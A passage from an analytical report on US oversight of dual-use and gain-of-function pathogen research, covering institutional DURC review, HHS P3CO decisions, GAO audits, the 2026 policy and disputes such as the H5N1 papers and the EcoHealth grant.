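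The committee could also wait to review a project until the university had won funding for it. Officials had considered making universities review proposals before submitting them, but eight of the 13 comments on this point objected that agencies fund fewer proposals than they receive, so much of the effort would be wasted. The Office of Science and Technology Policy dropped the idea and required only that the review be complete when the research began. A finding of DURC after the award would disrupt a project that everyone expected to start. The funding agency, however, had to complete its own risk assessment of any DURC before deciding whether to pay.

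### Who sits on the committee and who can challenge it

The committee needed at least five members, with enough expertise between them to judge the research done at their institution. Some members also had to understand federal policy, risk assessment, biosafety and biosecurity. A university could create a new committee, give the work to its biosafety committee, or use an outside body, such as a neighboring university's committee or a commercial one. In 12 of the 19 comments on using biosafety committees, commenters expected this to be less of a burden than starting another committee. In four, commenters opposed it or wanted more information, and they pointed out that judging misuse would be a new job for people who might not know how to do it.

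The conflict-of-interest rule required a member who was involved in the project or had a direct financial interest in it to step aside, except to answer the committee's questions. This removed the most obvious source of bias, but it did not address the university's own interest in the grant. The policy didn't require any member to come from outside the university. A university that wanted more independence could hire an external committee, though it would still choose which one.

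The funding agency provided a check on this bias. It assessed the research separately and could reject the institution's view of the effects, its DURC determination or its mitigation plan. The agency had to consult the institution about any disagreement, but it made the final determination. However, an agency official reading proposals and progress reports knows less about a laboratory than the researchers' colleagues at the institution do.

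U.S. Government policy required each institution to let investigators appeal a finding that their research was DURC. It provided no appeal against the opposite finding, even for a committee member who had voted against it. However, the government's companion guide suggested that an institution with serious remaining concerns could consult the funding agency.

Institutions had to keep records of their reviews for the length of the grant plus three years, and for at least eight years in total unless the law required a shorter period. They had to disclose their review process to anyone who asked, but not the decisions or the reasons for them. The draft policy had gone slightly further by requiring committees to make their procedures accessible to the public, but it excluded the details of particular cases and the minutes of meetings.

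### The questions in the federal guide

The companion guide, NIH's *Tools for the Identification, Assessment, Management, and Responsible Communication* (2014), turns the one-sentence definition of DURC into a series of questions that committees could use, change or ignore.

The guide begins with how someone could misuse the results. The committee considers what knowledge or products the research will generate, who will have access to them, and how new they are. Results that apply to more common or less harmful organisms raise more concern, as do results that reveal a weakness in vaccines, treatments or public health preparations. In the plague project, the committee would ask whether other scientists had already described the same kind of resistance and in how much detail.

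To answer the question about novelty, a committee had to compare the research information with what was already available, a comparison the definition of DURC does not include. NIH tells committees that information already widely available is generally of lower concern. An AI evaluator assessing uplift has to make a similar comparison, but in the DURC process it was one optional consideration among many, and a committee could find that research was DURC without settling it.

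The committee next considers how easily someone could misuse the results. It asks what skill, equipment and materials a wrongdoer would need, and whether they could use the results at once or would have to wait for further scientific advances. If the results are dangerous only in combination with other information, the committee asks whether that information is already available. It gives more weight to misuse that could happen soon than to misuse that could happen only much later.

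NIH treats the likelihood of misuse mostly as a matter of feasibility. It does not expect committee members to have expertise in national security, so they do not have to estimate how many people want to spread plague. They judge how easily someone could do it, using phrases such as "highly likely" or "with great difficulty" instead of percentages. This is reasonable, because microbiologists know much more about laboratory work than about terrorism.

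The committee assesses the magnitude of the potential harm by considering which parts of society the misuse would affect and whether the effect on people, animals or plants would be minor, moderate or major. Available countermeasures can reduce the concern. For example, resistance to one drug matters less if doctors have several others that work against the microbiologist's strain.

The questions about benefits come after the DURC decision. They cover the work's value to public health, agriculture, security and other scientists, how widely the results would apply, and how soon anyone would benefit. NIH deliberately made this list shorter because it assumed that committee members already knew how to assess the benefits of research and had less practice assessing the risks.

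### Combining the answers

A committee could answer all these questions and still not know whether the research was DURC, because the guide contains no scores, weights or cutoffs. Under the guide, reviewers consider the risks they have identified and then apply the definition.

Suppose two committees review the plague project and agree on all the facts. The result would be new, a wrongdoer would need considerable skill to use it, and an outbreak of the resistant strain would be severe. The first committee decides that the project isn't DURC, because a result only an expert can use is not one that someone could "directly" misapply. The second decides that the project is DURC, because the severity of plague outweighs the difficulty of using the result. Both have followed the guide. They disagree about how to weigh difficulty against severity, and more information about plague wouldn't settle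 that.

NIH warns that the usual talk of "weighing" or "balancing" risks and benefits suggests that reviewers can quantify both and measure them on the same scale, which is "rarely, if ever, the case." It recommends that people of diverse backgrounds discuss the project until they reach a consensus. The discussion should expose their biases and hidden assumptions, and cover who would benefit, who would bear the risk, and whether that distribution is fair.

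Discussion probably does improve individual judgments, but its value depends on who takes part. Five colleagues who trained in the same field and work on the same campus may share the assumption that most needs questioning. A consensus also hides how close the decision was. A university that reports a project as DURC must describe the basis for the committee's finding, but the policy does not require it to mention that two of the five members disagreed.

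NIH expected almost every project to go ahead. In its view, institutions can develop and carry out a suitable mitigation plan for "the vast majority of cases of DURC," and the assessment is meant to promote responsible research, not restrict it. If the committee thinks the only adequate measure is to cancel the research or withhold its results, the guide suggests consulting the funding agency.

A committee that lets nearly everything proceed would therefore be doing what the guide predicted, but its approval rate can't show which of two explanations is correct. Most of the projects may have been safe enough with a good plan, and investigators may have already dropped or redesigned their worst ideas because they knew a review was coming. Or scientists may be reluctant to obstruct their colleagues, and the committee may approve whatever it sees.

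Other figures could separate them, such as how many plans changed an experiment, how many investigators withdrew a project after review, and how often outside experts agreed with a decision to clear a project. The 2014 policy did not require anyone to publish these figures, or even the number of projects that committees found to be DURC. Funding agencies should be able to count the determinations, because institutions had to report them, but the reports would not include projects that committees dismissed for lack of a listed effect.

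### Where projects can slip through

The procedure relied on the investigator both at the start and after the committee had cleared a project. Most people know which organism they are working with, so the initial notice required little judgment. Noticing that a project had drifted toward one of the seven effects was harder, and nobody else at the university had a regular duty to check. Of the 16 comments on this issue, 12 described some continuing review by the investigator or the committee as reasonable, but some institutions feared that they would have to monitor every such project forever. The Office of Science and Technology Policy responded by leaving the task to the investigator.

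Self-reporting could also cost the university money. A breach of the policy could lead the government to cut funding for the project and for other life sciences research at the same institution. The university had to report its own breaches within 30 days, so an honest report about one laboratory might put other laboratories' funding at risk. That risk could discourage reporting, but it also gave the university a reason to prevent breaches, and it is hard to say which effect was stronger.

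Committees also had little opportunity to learn from one another. Each institution reported to the agency that funded the project, and the policy created no shared record of decisions that a committee could consult in a similar case. The government prepared case studies to show how a review should work, but worked examples don't show how other committees have treated borderline cases. The government could also ask its biosecurity advisory board for recommendations on especially complex cases.

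Before the policy took effect, some commenters warned that institutions might lack the expertise to identify DURC and that reviews might vary considerably between them. Five worried about joint projects in which partner institutions reach different conclusions. The government responded by making the institution that received the grant responsible for consistent oversight by all the partners. It did not explain how that institution should settle a disagreement, and a university leading a project has no obvious authority over another university's committee.

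### What biosafety staff reported in 2024

Some evidence about how institutions applied the rules comes from a survey by Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024), *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*. They surveyed people affiliated with ABSA International, the biosafety profession's association, and the contacts for biosafety committees listed with NIH. Between 8 March and 10 April 2024, they sent the questionnaire to 1,096 people and received 541 full or partial responses, a rate of 49.4 percent. They excluded 21 respondents from outside the United States, leaving 520. All the responses predate the government's May 2024 policy, so they concern the older rules.

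One question was whether the respondent's workplace also reviewed experiments that the 2014 policy did not cover, such as work with unlisted agents. Only 300 people answered it:

| Type of institution | Said that it reviews work outside the policy's scope | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | 93 of 180 | 51.67% |
| Government | 14 of 35 | 40% |
| Commercial | 7 of 25 | 28% |
| Consulting | 6 of 10 | 60% |
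| Other | 14 of 50 | 28% |

The variation across the five groups was statistically significant, but several groups were small. The difference between academic and government institutions could easily be due to chance, and the consulting figure is based on only ten people. The difference between academic and commercial institutions is more convincing. Staffing also seems to matter. Of the 94 respondents from institutions with at least five biosafety or biosecurity staff, 53 reported this wider review, compared with 10 of the 50 from institutions with only one.

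These answers imply that a project's chance of review depended partly on where the investigator worked. If the microbiologist had studied an unlisted bacterium instead of plague, the policy would have allowed one university to examine her project for misuse and another to skip the review.

Gillum and colleagues' survey also suggests that misuse was a secondary concern for many of the people responsible for preventing it. Of the 295 respondents who described how they divided their time, 205 spent all or most of it on biosafety, which is about preventing accidents, and only 17 spent all or most of it on biosecurity. Fifty of the 407 who answered did not know whether their workplace did research subject to the DURC policy. On average, respondents rated the policy's effectiveness at reducing risk at 2.80 out of 5.

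In the survey, more than 60 respondents, from at least 49 institutions, said that their institution did research that might generate enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, but only three institutions had submitted such research to HHS for review. Gillum and colleagues suggest three possible explanations: the respondents may have understood the definition differently from HHS, most of the work may have lacked federal funding, or HHS may have missed most of it. The survey results aren't enough to tell which is right. Differing definitions seem likely to explain part of the gap, because the category depends on a prediction about how a pathogen will behave, and the question was only about research that "may" generate one.

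A survey of staff cannot show whether any committee reached the right decision. Gillum and colleagues did not ask how many projects the committees had reviewed or what they decided, and the results do not show whether institutions that review unlisted agents do so carefully or with a single checkbox. About half of the people invited did not reply, and those who did may work at institutions that take the subject more seriously. Some institutions had more than one respondent, so the percentages describe respondents rather than institutions. The opinions are also hard to interpret. People who thought well of their institution's system for reporting violations also tended to rate the DURC policy as effective, but Gillum and colleagues acknowledge that some people may be more optimistic about systems in general.

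### What the 2026 policy asks of institutions

The U.S. Government's 2026 policy gives the investigator a larger part in the decision. Under the 2014 rules, the microbiologist's project went to the committee because it involved plague bacteria, and the committee then classified it. Now the committee becomes involved only if she thinks the work may be DGOF or potential DGOF research. Every applicant for federal life sciences funding must make this judgment before applying and attest to it in writing.

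The university also has to attest that it has evaluated each proposal and that the investigator's attestation is correct. A careful university will check investigators' negative answers, but the policy does not require the IRE to do so. Under the old list of agents, some projects went to the committee even when their investigators saw no danger. Without that list, an investigator who fails to recognize a problem may be the only scientist at the university who considers whether the project is dangerous.

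The initial risk-benefit analysis comes before submission, so universities have to do some of the early work they persuaded officials to drop in 2014. The full assessment and a mitigation plan are due only if the agency is considering funding the project.

The policy requires committee members to have no conflicts of interest with the research they review, which is broader than the earlier rule about direct financial interests. It also encourages universities to include members of the local community. But the committee prepares its analysis "in conjunction with" the investigator, who has the largest conflict. The 2014 policy also called for a continuing dialogue with the investigator, and a committee could hardly assess the work without one. However, the committee used to decide whether research was DURC. It now helps write the case that federal reviewers will judge, so its independence matters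 less if those reviewers are thorough.

Deliberately false attestations carry the same penalty as failing to recognize and report unanticipated DGOF research, which can include the loss of federal life sciences funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation may count as a violation by the university, so the university has a reason to examine attestations it might otherwise accept.

The same penalty could discourage people from admitting mistakes. If the microbiologist realizes partway through the project that it may be DGOF research, she has to stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours, knowing that officials might decide she should have recognized it earlier. Aviation regulators have long faced this problem with pilots who report their own errors, and one common solution is to promise leniency for prompt reports. The 2026 policy makes no such promise.

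It also contains no appeal procedure, even though a finding that research is DGOF now rules out federal funding. The IRE must keep whatever records it needs to demonstrate compliance, but no minimum retention period is set. The federal review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, and if the reports include reasons, committees could use them as something like precedents. However, the reports would cover only projects that reach the federal body, so a committee deciding whether a project should go there still couldn't see how other committees had reasoned about the same question.

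## The federal second review of enhanced pandemic pathogens and its four decisions

Research that might produce an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP) faced a second, federal review. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) created this review, known as P3CO, in 2017 for projects its own agencies were considering funding. University committees made their decisions mostly in private, but HHS has published at least the outcome for each of the four projects its review group has considered.

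### From the funding agency to the department and back

The process began after peer reviewers had rated a proposal scientifically sound. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the funding agency then had to decide whether the research was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP). Proposals that did not meet this standard continued through the ordinary grant process. The agency referred the others to a multidisciplinary group at HHS, coordinated by the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR).

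To make the agency's decision, an official had to predict what the experiment would produce, and then whether that organism, which did not yet exist, would spread widely among people and make them severely ill. Officials could agree on what the experiment would produce but disagree on how dangerous it would be.

The framework did not treat a pathogen found in nature as enhanced, however dangerous it was. It also excluded surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing samples, and activities associated with making vaccines, such as growing virus strains that replicate quickly. These exclusions protected routine public health work, but they gave an agency a second reason not to refer a project. Besides concluding that the result would be harmless, it could conclude that the project was surveillance or vaccine development.

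When an agency referred a project, it sent the review group a risk-benefit analysis and a risk mitigation plan. The group assessed the risks, the benefits and the researchers' ability to work safely, then made a nonbinding recommendation. The agency decided whether to fund the project and on what conditions, monitored compliance, and reported its decision to the group and to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

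The same agency therefore controlled the first and last steps. In practice this was the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that funds most work on pandemic pathogens. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told GAO in 2022 that it had received no funding requests for ePPP research, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it had never funded any.

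### The eight criteria

GAO reproduces the criteria that the HHS group applied:

1. Independent experts have reviewed the research and found it scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible alternative would answer the same question equally well with less risk.
5. The investigator and the institution have shown that they can work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
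6. The researchers will probably communicate the results responsibly, so that society gets the benefit.
7. The type of funding lets officials manage the risks and oversee the work throughout.
8. The research is ethically justifiable, considering values such as avoiding harm, justice and scientific freedom.

The review makes a pathogen's danger a condition of approval. The reasoning is probably that an enhanced strain is worth making only if the pathogen might cause a pandemic anyway, since otherwise the experiment would create a risk without helping anyone prepare for a pandemic.

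Whether a proposal meets the criterion about alternatives depends heavily on how the investigator words the research question. An investigator who asks which changes would let a particular bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals may have no substitute for making a virus that does, but there are many safer ways to make progress on the broader question of how to prepare for an influenza pandemic. Narrowly worded proposals have an advantage because the criterion refers to alternatives that address "the same question."

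Deliberate misuse comes up mainly under the criteria on security and communication. The other criteria would be much the same if laboratory accidents were the only danger. The P3CO review is therefore a less direct precedent for AI uplift than the DURC definition, which is entirely about what others could do with the results. It is still a useful example of a small expert group applying written criteria to a forecast.

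### What happened to the four projects

The public record is a single web page, ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, which gives these outcomes:

| Referred | Project | Finding of the HHS group | What NIAID did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 avian influenza | Acceptable with changes | Released the funds in 2019 |
| 2018 | Transmissibility of avian influenza viruses in mammals | Acceptable with changes | Released the funds in 2019; support ended in August 2020 |
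| 2019 | Centers of Excellence for Influenza Research and Surveillance | ePPP parts not acceptable as proposed | Funded only the other parts, until March 2021 |
| 2024 | Not disclosed; mainly ePPP work | ePPP parts not acceptable as proposed | Funded nothing |

The two projects reviewed in 2018 had passed peer review and received grants in 2013, but the government's 2014 pause on certain gain-of-function experiments stopped part of the work. NIAID let the researchers spend the money on other research under the same grants until the new review process was in place.

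For these two projects, ASPR gives some reasons. The group recommended changes that would increase the benefits and reduce the risks, and NIAID made those changes conditions of the grants. The group also found no feasible, less risky method that would answer the same question equally well. ASPR doesn't say what the changes were or how the group decided that the remaining risk was worth taking.

HHS gives no reasons for the two refusals. The ePPP work was "not acceptable for HHS funding as proposed," but a reader can't tell whether it failed on safety, on benefits or because a safer method existed. ASPR withholds even the subject of the 2024 project because NIAID did not fund it. HHS explains the refusals least, although a scientist planning a similar experiment would learn more from a refusal than from an approval.

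The public accounts also differ on what the group decided in 2019. GAO reported in 2023 that the group had found this project acceptable with additional risk mitigation measures. NIH told GAO that it funded the proposal after a revision replaced the ePPP work with other methods. If GAO's account is right, NIH was more cautious than the group required, whereas under ASPR's account the group rejected the project and NIAID followed its advice.

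Both accounts say that NIH did not fund the ePPP work, but they differ on whether the group approved two or all three of its first three projects, and on whether the funding agency ever departed from the group's advice. The discrepancy may come from how someone summarized a conditional answer, since the same letter could be described as "acceptable if you change the method" or "not acceptable as proposed." Outsiders can't resolve the discrepancy without the group's written recommendation.

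### Why four decisions cannot show consistency

As far as the public record shows, HHS never asked a second group to judge any of the four projects, or the same group to judge one of them twice.

The closest comparison is between the two projects from 2018, which both concerned the transmission of avian influenza and received the same decision. This is mildly reassuring, but the same group reviewed both that year and may well have discussed them together, so the second decision wasn't independent of the first.

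It is even harder to tell why the group approved the first two projects and refused the next two. The refused projects may have been more dangerous. The group may also have become stricter, or found it easier to refuse a new proposal than to end research that NIH had chosen to support years earlier. Any of these could explain the decisions, but only the first fits a group that applied the same standard to all four projects.

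Even a proper test on four projects would have been weak evidence that the review was reliable, because two panels that often disagree could still agree on all four by chance. If a second panel disagreed with the original group on 30 percent of such cases, the two would still agree on four in a row about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). At a disagreement rate of 50 percent, this would happen one time in 16.

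### Most outcomes depended on referral

The HHS group saw only the proposals an agency sent it. It could not call in a proposal that NIAID had decided was outside the framework, so for every project except these four, the agency or the applicant made the final decision on whether the work was ePPP research.

According to GAO's January 2026 report, an internal committee at NIAID looked at proposals involving potential pandemic pathogens that the institute was considering for funding, and decided which ones the department had to review. Applicants whose proposals needed review could go ahead with it, change or remove the work that required it, or submit a new proposal.

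Changing the work is often the best result, because a safer experiment may answer the same question. It is also quicker for the scientist, who avoids a review of uncertain length. But a project redesigned at this stage never reaches the HHS group or appears on ASPR's page. There were four referrals in seven years, possibly because applicants dropped experiments to avoid review, in which case most of the effect of P3CO review may have occurred at this stage. Or NIAID's committee may have interpreted the framework narrowly and found little to refer.

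GAO notes that NIH identified 21 projects or awards with experiments covered by the 2014 funding pause. Only two projects subject to the pause later went before the HHS group. NIH may have had good reason not to refer the other 19. The pause applied to work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful, whereas an ePPP had to be likely to cause widespread, severe human disease. Some of the projects had probably also ended or changed by 2018. Still, much depended on referral decisions that left no public record, and the later disputes over EcoHealth Alliance's coronavirus research and a Boston University experiment were partly about whether such work should have gone to HHS.

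Suppose ten proposals involve ePPPs and the agency recognizes four of them. Even if the group judges those four perfectly, six dangerous projects still go ahead without its review. A better rule for referral might reduce that number.

### What GAO found in 2023

GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found the main weakness in the rule for referral. Without a standard for "reasonably anticipated," HHS could not be sure that it was reviewing every proposal it should. GAO called the possible interpretations "potentially inconsistent," a conclusion about what the wording allows, not a measured rate of disagreement between officials.

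GAO compared the framework with five features it looks for in the oversight of fields where accidents are rare but could be very serious, such as nuclear safety and oil and gas. An overseer should perform reviews, share key information, have enough technical expertise, be structurally separate from the people it oversees, and have the authority to enforce its requirements. GAO concluded that the framework did not fully meet these standards after examining federal policies and documents from the two grants that HHS approved, and interviewing officials and ten outside experts, one of them an organization representing biosafety officers.

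The report made three recommendations:

- HHS should work with its funding agencies to write down a standard for "reasonably anticipated."
- HHS should tell researchers, Congress and the public more about the review, including the expertise of the people involved and how they apply the criteria.
- CDC should assess a gap in the separate program that regulates dangerous pathogens. The law lets HHS relax that program's requirements for at most 60 days in a public health emergency, which had discouraged officials from adding the virus that causes COVID-19 to the list.

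HHS agreed with the recommendation about emergencies and took no position on the other two. By June 2023 CDC had asked for broader legal authority, and GAO later marked the emergency recommendation as implemented. In March 2025 HHS officials said they were "continuing to address" the recommendations about the standard and the public information. Both were still outstanding in December 2025, almost three years after the report.

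The July 2026 policy has superseded the request for a standard but does not really satisfy it, because its ban depends on another undefined phrase, "substantial risk."

### What HHS counts and does not publish

GAO returned to the subject in an audit from January 2024 to January 2026. Besides reviewing the literature on benefits and harms, the auditors examined how four parts of HHS (ASPR, CDC, FDA and NIH) review the risks of pathogen research before it begins. They read policies, guidance and forms, interviewed officials, and compared the procedures with federal biosafety guidance. They did not check whether the agencies followed the procedures, so the report can show that a sensible process exists on paper, but not that the agencies applied it well.

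The process was sound as designed. Agencies identified the risks of the pathogen and the experiment, assessed the proposed safeguards, and could refuse to fund work whose risks the researchers could not reduce. ASPR told the auditors that it does not fund gain-of-function research, while NIH asks its peer reviewers to flag biohazards and then has staff go through a checklist.

The main criticism was secrecy. Under the 2012 policy, agencies report to the president's homeland security adviser twice a year. Each report gives the number of projects that use any of the 15 listed agents, the number expected to produce one of the seven effects, and the number that meet the DURC definition, with a summary of the risks and safeguards. These three figures would show how much research each stage of screening rules out. An unusually low share at the last stage might mean that reviewers are lax or that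 the list catches too much harmless work. GAO reviewed the December 2024 reports, but the totals are not public.

The counts that did become public for 2017 to 2024 are much less informative:

| Agency | What officials told GAO |
|---|---|
| NIH | Supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the 15 listed agents, from December 2017 to June 2024 |
| ASPR | Had funded no DURC or ePPP research as of December 2024 |
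| FDA | Had funded no DURC or ePPP research as of December 2024; had never refused a pathogen project because of its risks |

The NIH figure counts work with certain organisms, and an unknown share of that work met the definition of DURC. Multiplying the figure by the number of years would not give a total, because many projects run for several years and are counted each year. FDA's record of no refusals is equally hard to interpret, because its committees could send a project back for changes and may have resolved problems that way.

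FDA officials said they don't publish more because nothing requires them to. ASPR and NIH officials pointed to the general information already on their websites. Officials at ASPR and CDC supported releasing totals, such as how many projects agencies had reviewed and how many they had rejected because of risk, though CDC wanted to consider security and proprietary information first.

That concern is reasonable for the details of an experiment, but it is hard to see how a total would help anyone make a weapon. The federal program that regulates dangerous pathogens already publishes how many restricted experiments it reviewed, approved and denied each year. Since June 2025, NIH has also required universities to post the minutes of their biosafety committee meetings. HHS therefore expects universities to explain their reasoning in more detail than its own review group has.

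GAO recommended that HHS publish nonsensitive information on the outcomes of its risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk, and the number of higher-risk projects it supports. HHS again neither agreed nor disagreed. It replied that it had suspended dangerous gain-of-function research and would ensure transparency once the new policy existed.

### The body that replaces the HHS group

The P3CO group served only HHS, whereas the new Independent Third-Party Review Body (ITPRB) will serve every federal funding agency. The P3CO group could recommend a project that would create an ePPP if the benefits justified the risks, but the ITPRB has to ensure that a project is not DGOF research at all. The two influenza projects from 2018 involved making viruses more transmissible, so they would probably fall under the ban today, whatever conditions a reviewer attached.

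The U.S. Government policy requires the review body to have a broad membership and lists molecular biology, microbiology, clinical medicine, biosafety, biosecurity, cybersecurity, medical countermeasures, law enforcement, national security, ethics and public health, among other fields. Intelligence and defense agencies must have a chance to contribute information. Members must have no conflicts of interest, and the body must provide their names, though the policy doesn't specify whether it must make them public.

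"Independent" and "third-party" may overstate the ITPRB's separation from the funding agencies. Those agencies set it up, its members include officials, and the policy doesn't prevent those officials from coming from an agency whose proposals they review. GAO's test for independence requires an overseer to be structurally separate from the people it oversees. Whether the ITPRB meets that test will depend on its charter, which it has yet to write.

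The body must also write its own review criteria. The 2017 framework had a public list of eight, but the new policy doesn't require the body to publish their replacements. RAND proposed objective DGOF criteria in a September 2026 working paper, early enough for the body to adopt something like them from the start.

A review should normally take no more than 90 days, but agency heads can request one within 30 days if the benefits exceed the risks and the work is either critical to national security or necessary for responding to a declared health or agricultural emergency. This condition is awkward because someone has to conclude that the benefits exceed the risks before the expedited review begins, even though the research is being reviewed because of its risks.

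The ITPRB's annual public report must leave out confidential business information and anything that might compromise security. If the ITPRB gives its reasons, especially for refusals, the report could be a much better record than ASPR's page. Otherwise, it could be the same kind of record with more entries.

The power to audit negative attestations is the biggest improvement on P3CO review, because it applies to projects that nobody referred. But the U.S. Government policy caps these audits at 25 percent and sets no minimum.

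When mistakes are rare, a small audit can easily miss all of them. Suppose that investigators submit 20,000 negative attestations in a year and 20 of them are wrong. An audit of 25 percent would cover 5,000 attestations and should include about five of the mistakes, with less than a 1 percent chance of including none. An audit of 1 percent would cover 200, and about four times out of five it would include no mistakes. An official could then report a clean audit even though 20 projects had been missed. Even the larger audit works only if the auditors can recognize a mistake, and checking 5,000 proposals properly would take far more work than a small expert body can do alone.

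It is also unclear which attestations the body will receive. The audit provision covers "all negative attestations," but another passage requires agencies to send the ITPRB the negative and positive attestations on potential DGOF proposals and certain international research. On a narrow reading, the body would receive an investigator's negative attestation only if someone else had already flagged the proposal, so the audit would miss the projects it is best suited to find. The broader reading fits the audit power better, but agency guidance will have to confirm it.

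The deadline for creating the ITPRB is 18 October 2026. As of 7 October, there appeared to be no news coverage of its creation, its members, or any full agency guidance on carrying out the policy, although an official notice could have gone unreported. The deadline for that guidance is unclear, because one section of the policy sets it at 17 November and another at 16 January 2027.

NIH has published one related document, a draft biosafety policy that is open for comment until 19 October. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the policy would extend the agency's rules on genetically modified material to all biohazards and strengthen universities' biosafety committees. It would replace those rules, so it isn't a substitute for guidance on what counts as DGOF research. Meanwhile, funding for potential DGOF research remains suspended, and no project can get the review that would release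 it.

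## Four disputes in which reviewers gave different answers

HHS never asked two groups to judge the same project under its 2017 framework. Public disputes over particular studies are the next best evidence, because scientists, committees and officials sometimes reached opposite conclusions about the same work. A changed answer isn't always a mistake, since the facts, the rule or the decision-maker may also have changed. Reviewers are inconsistent only if they reach different answers from the same facts under the same rule.

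### The H5N1 influenza papers

In the fall of 2011, the federal biosecurity advisory board, NSABB, reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 avian influenza, one by Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin. Both described laboratory-modified viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, a common animal model for human influenza. The experiments were already finished, so the board could only advise on how much of the work to publish.

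In December the board recommended leaving out key details. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that members valued the main finding because nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. But they feared the details would enable others to make such a virus. The board's account includes no vote count for this first decision.

Three months later the board reversed itself. In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a consultation where participants discussed unpublished data and the authors clarified their results. According to MDedge, Fouchier said at an open meeting that month that his virus was less transmissible and less pathogenic than early press reports had suggested. Both authors revised their papers, and HHS reconvened the board in closed session on 29 and 30 March. Board members also received new, non-public epidemiological information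 and a classified security briefing.

The board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 that Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions should be published after further scientific review and revision. The six dissenters opposed publishing them.

NSABB used its own 2007 definition of DURC but had a separate test for publication. It favored open publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a "significant and near-term risk," or the risks of misuse were so great that no benefit could justify them. The board concluded that both revised papers still raised dual-use concerns, but research could raise such concerns and still pass the publication test.

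The majority thought the mutations in the papers did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also expected more benefit than before, because new field data suggested that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance and help officials choose strains for vaccines. And they worried that other countries would see redaction as the United States withholding useful health information, and would cooperate less.

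The six read the same manuscript and thought Fouchier's modified viruses did appear to spread through the air while remaining as pathogenic as the parent strain. They therefore considered the data "immediately and directly enabling." They also doubted the benefits. Viruses in nature might evolve differently, so focusing on the laboratory mutations could distract surveillance teams from more important ones, and the surveillance system was poorly equipped to detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because he had used less virulent strains.

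The disagreement was largely about what Fouchier had made. If the 12 had interpreted his data as the six did, some of them would probably have voted the other way. The board also advised that his paper should not include any additional information that would let someone build a virus with both properties.

The best defense of the December decision is that a journal can publish withheld details later but can't take back details it has published. The six dissenters could make the same argument in March, especially since they expected little near-term benefit. The majority could reply that redaction is a good compromise only if health officials can still get the missing details, and the board itself noted a pressing need for a workable way to share them.

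New facts best explain the reversal. MDedge quotes the board as saying that additional information had "changed the Board's risk/benefit calculation." Outsiders can't fully check this, because some of the information was secret. The rule may also have shifted a little. In explaining its December decision, the board referred to misuse in general, while the March majority asked whether misuse was possible in the near term.

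### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

In May 2014 NIAID, the NIH institute for infectious diseases, awarded a five-year grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would emerge in people. EcoHealth gave some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The funding pause that began that October covered work "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more pathogenic or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route.

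After a progress report in May 2016, NIAID asked whether the pause covered EcoHealth's work on chimeric viruses, which combine parts of different viruses. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), the basis for its later decision to bar EcoHealth from federal funding, describes the exchange. EcoHealth replied that its proposed MERS-like viruses were highly unlikely to have any pathogenic potential, and offered to stop and notify NIAID if any of them grew much faster than expected. On 7 July NIAID decided that the pause did not apply and made EcoHealth's offer a condition of the grant.

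The decision followed an informal discussion by email. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article by U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group that obtained the messages, reports that the program officer sent the question to more than a dozen colleagues. A branch chief replied that the SARS-like viruses were "technically not covered by the pause." She thought the MERS work had more potential to be gain-of-function research, but that EcoHealth had the right stopping rules in place. Several others replied that they had no concerns. One official later asked whether the Wuhan laboratory's containment needed approval, but the discussion ended after a colleague concluded the work was probably outside the rules for select agents.

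The committee also relied on the applicant's account of the evidence. EcoHealth cited a 2015 study to argue that its chimeras should not be more harmful to animals. It also cited a paper that the same laboratory had published three months earlier. U.S. Right to Know points out that EcoHealth didn't mention that paper's conclusion that the closely related bat viruses could infect people directly and might spread among them to a limited extent.

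There were two possible reasons for exempting the SARS-like viruses. The branch chief's remark suggests that they didn't count as SARS viruses, so no prediction about their behavior was needed. But NIAID also predicted in its formal letter that the work was not reasonably anticipated to make the viruses more pathogenic or transmissible in mammals. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University professor and longtime critic of gain-of-function research, called the claim about the category a "deliberate misrepresentation" of the pause. The pause's wording gives him an arguable case about its scope, but the emails are better evidence of a casual review than of an intent to deceive.

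NIAID reviewed the grant again in 2018 under the P3CO framework and reached the same answer. In a letter to Congress, NIH (2021) explained that the research did not involve enhanced potential pandemic pathogens because the bat viruses "had not been shown to infect humans." This reason differed from both of those given in 2016. It also sets a standard of evidence that is hard to meet for viruses scientists have only recently found in bats, since few people will have had a chance to catch them.

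NIAID's strongest reply is that both rules depended on what officials could reasonably anticipate, so a surprising result doesn't prove the forecast was unreasonable. The reporting condition was a sensible precaution in case the forecast was wrong. Critics can answer that officials who plan for an outcome must have anticipated it to some degree. Without a definition of "reasonably anticipated," both positions are defensible.

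NIAID's internal procedure supported the critics on one point. The HHS Office of Inspector General's audit of the grants, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), notes that staff were supposed to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding whether to send research to the institute's own P3CO committee. The auditors did not judge whether NIAID's scientific decisions were right, but recommended that NIH check whether staff were following this rule.

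### Whether the virus crossed the reporting threshold

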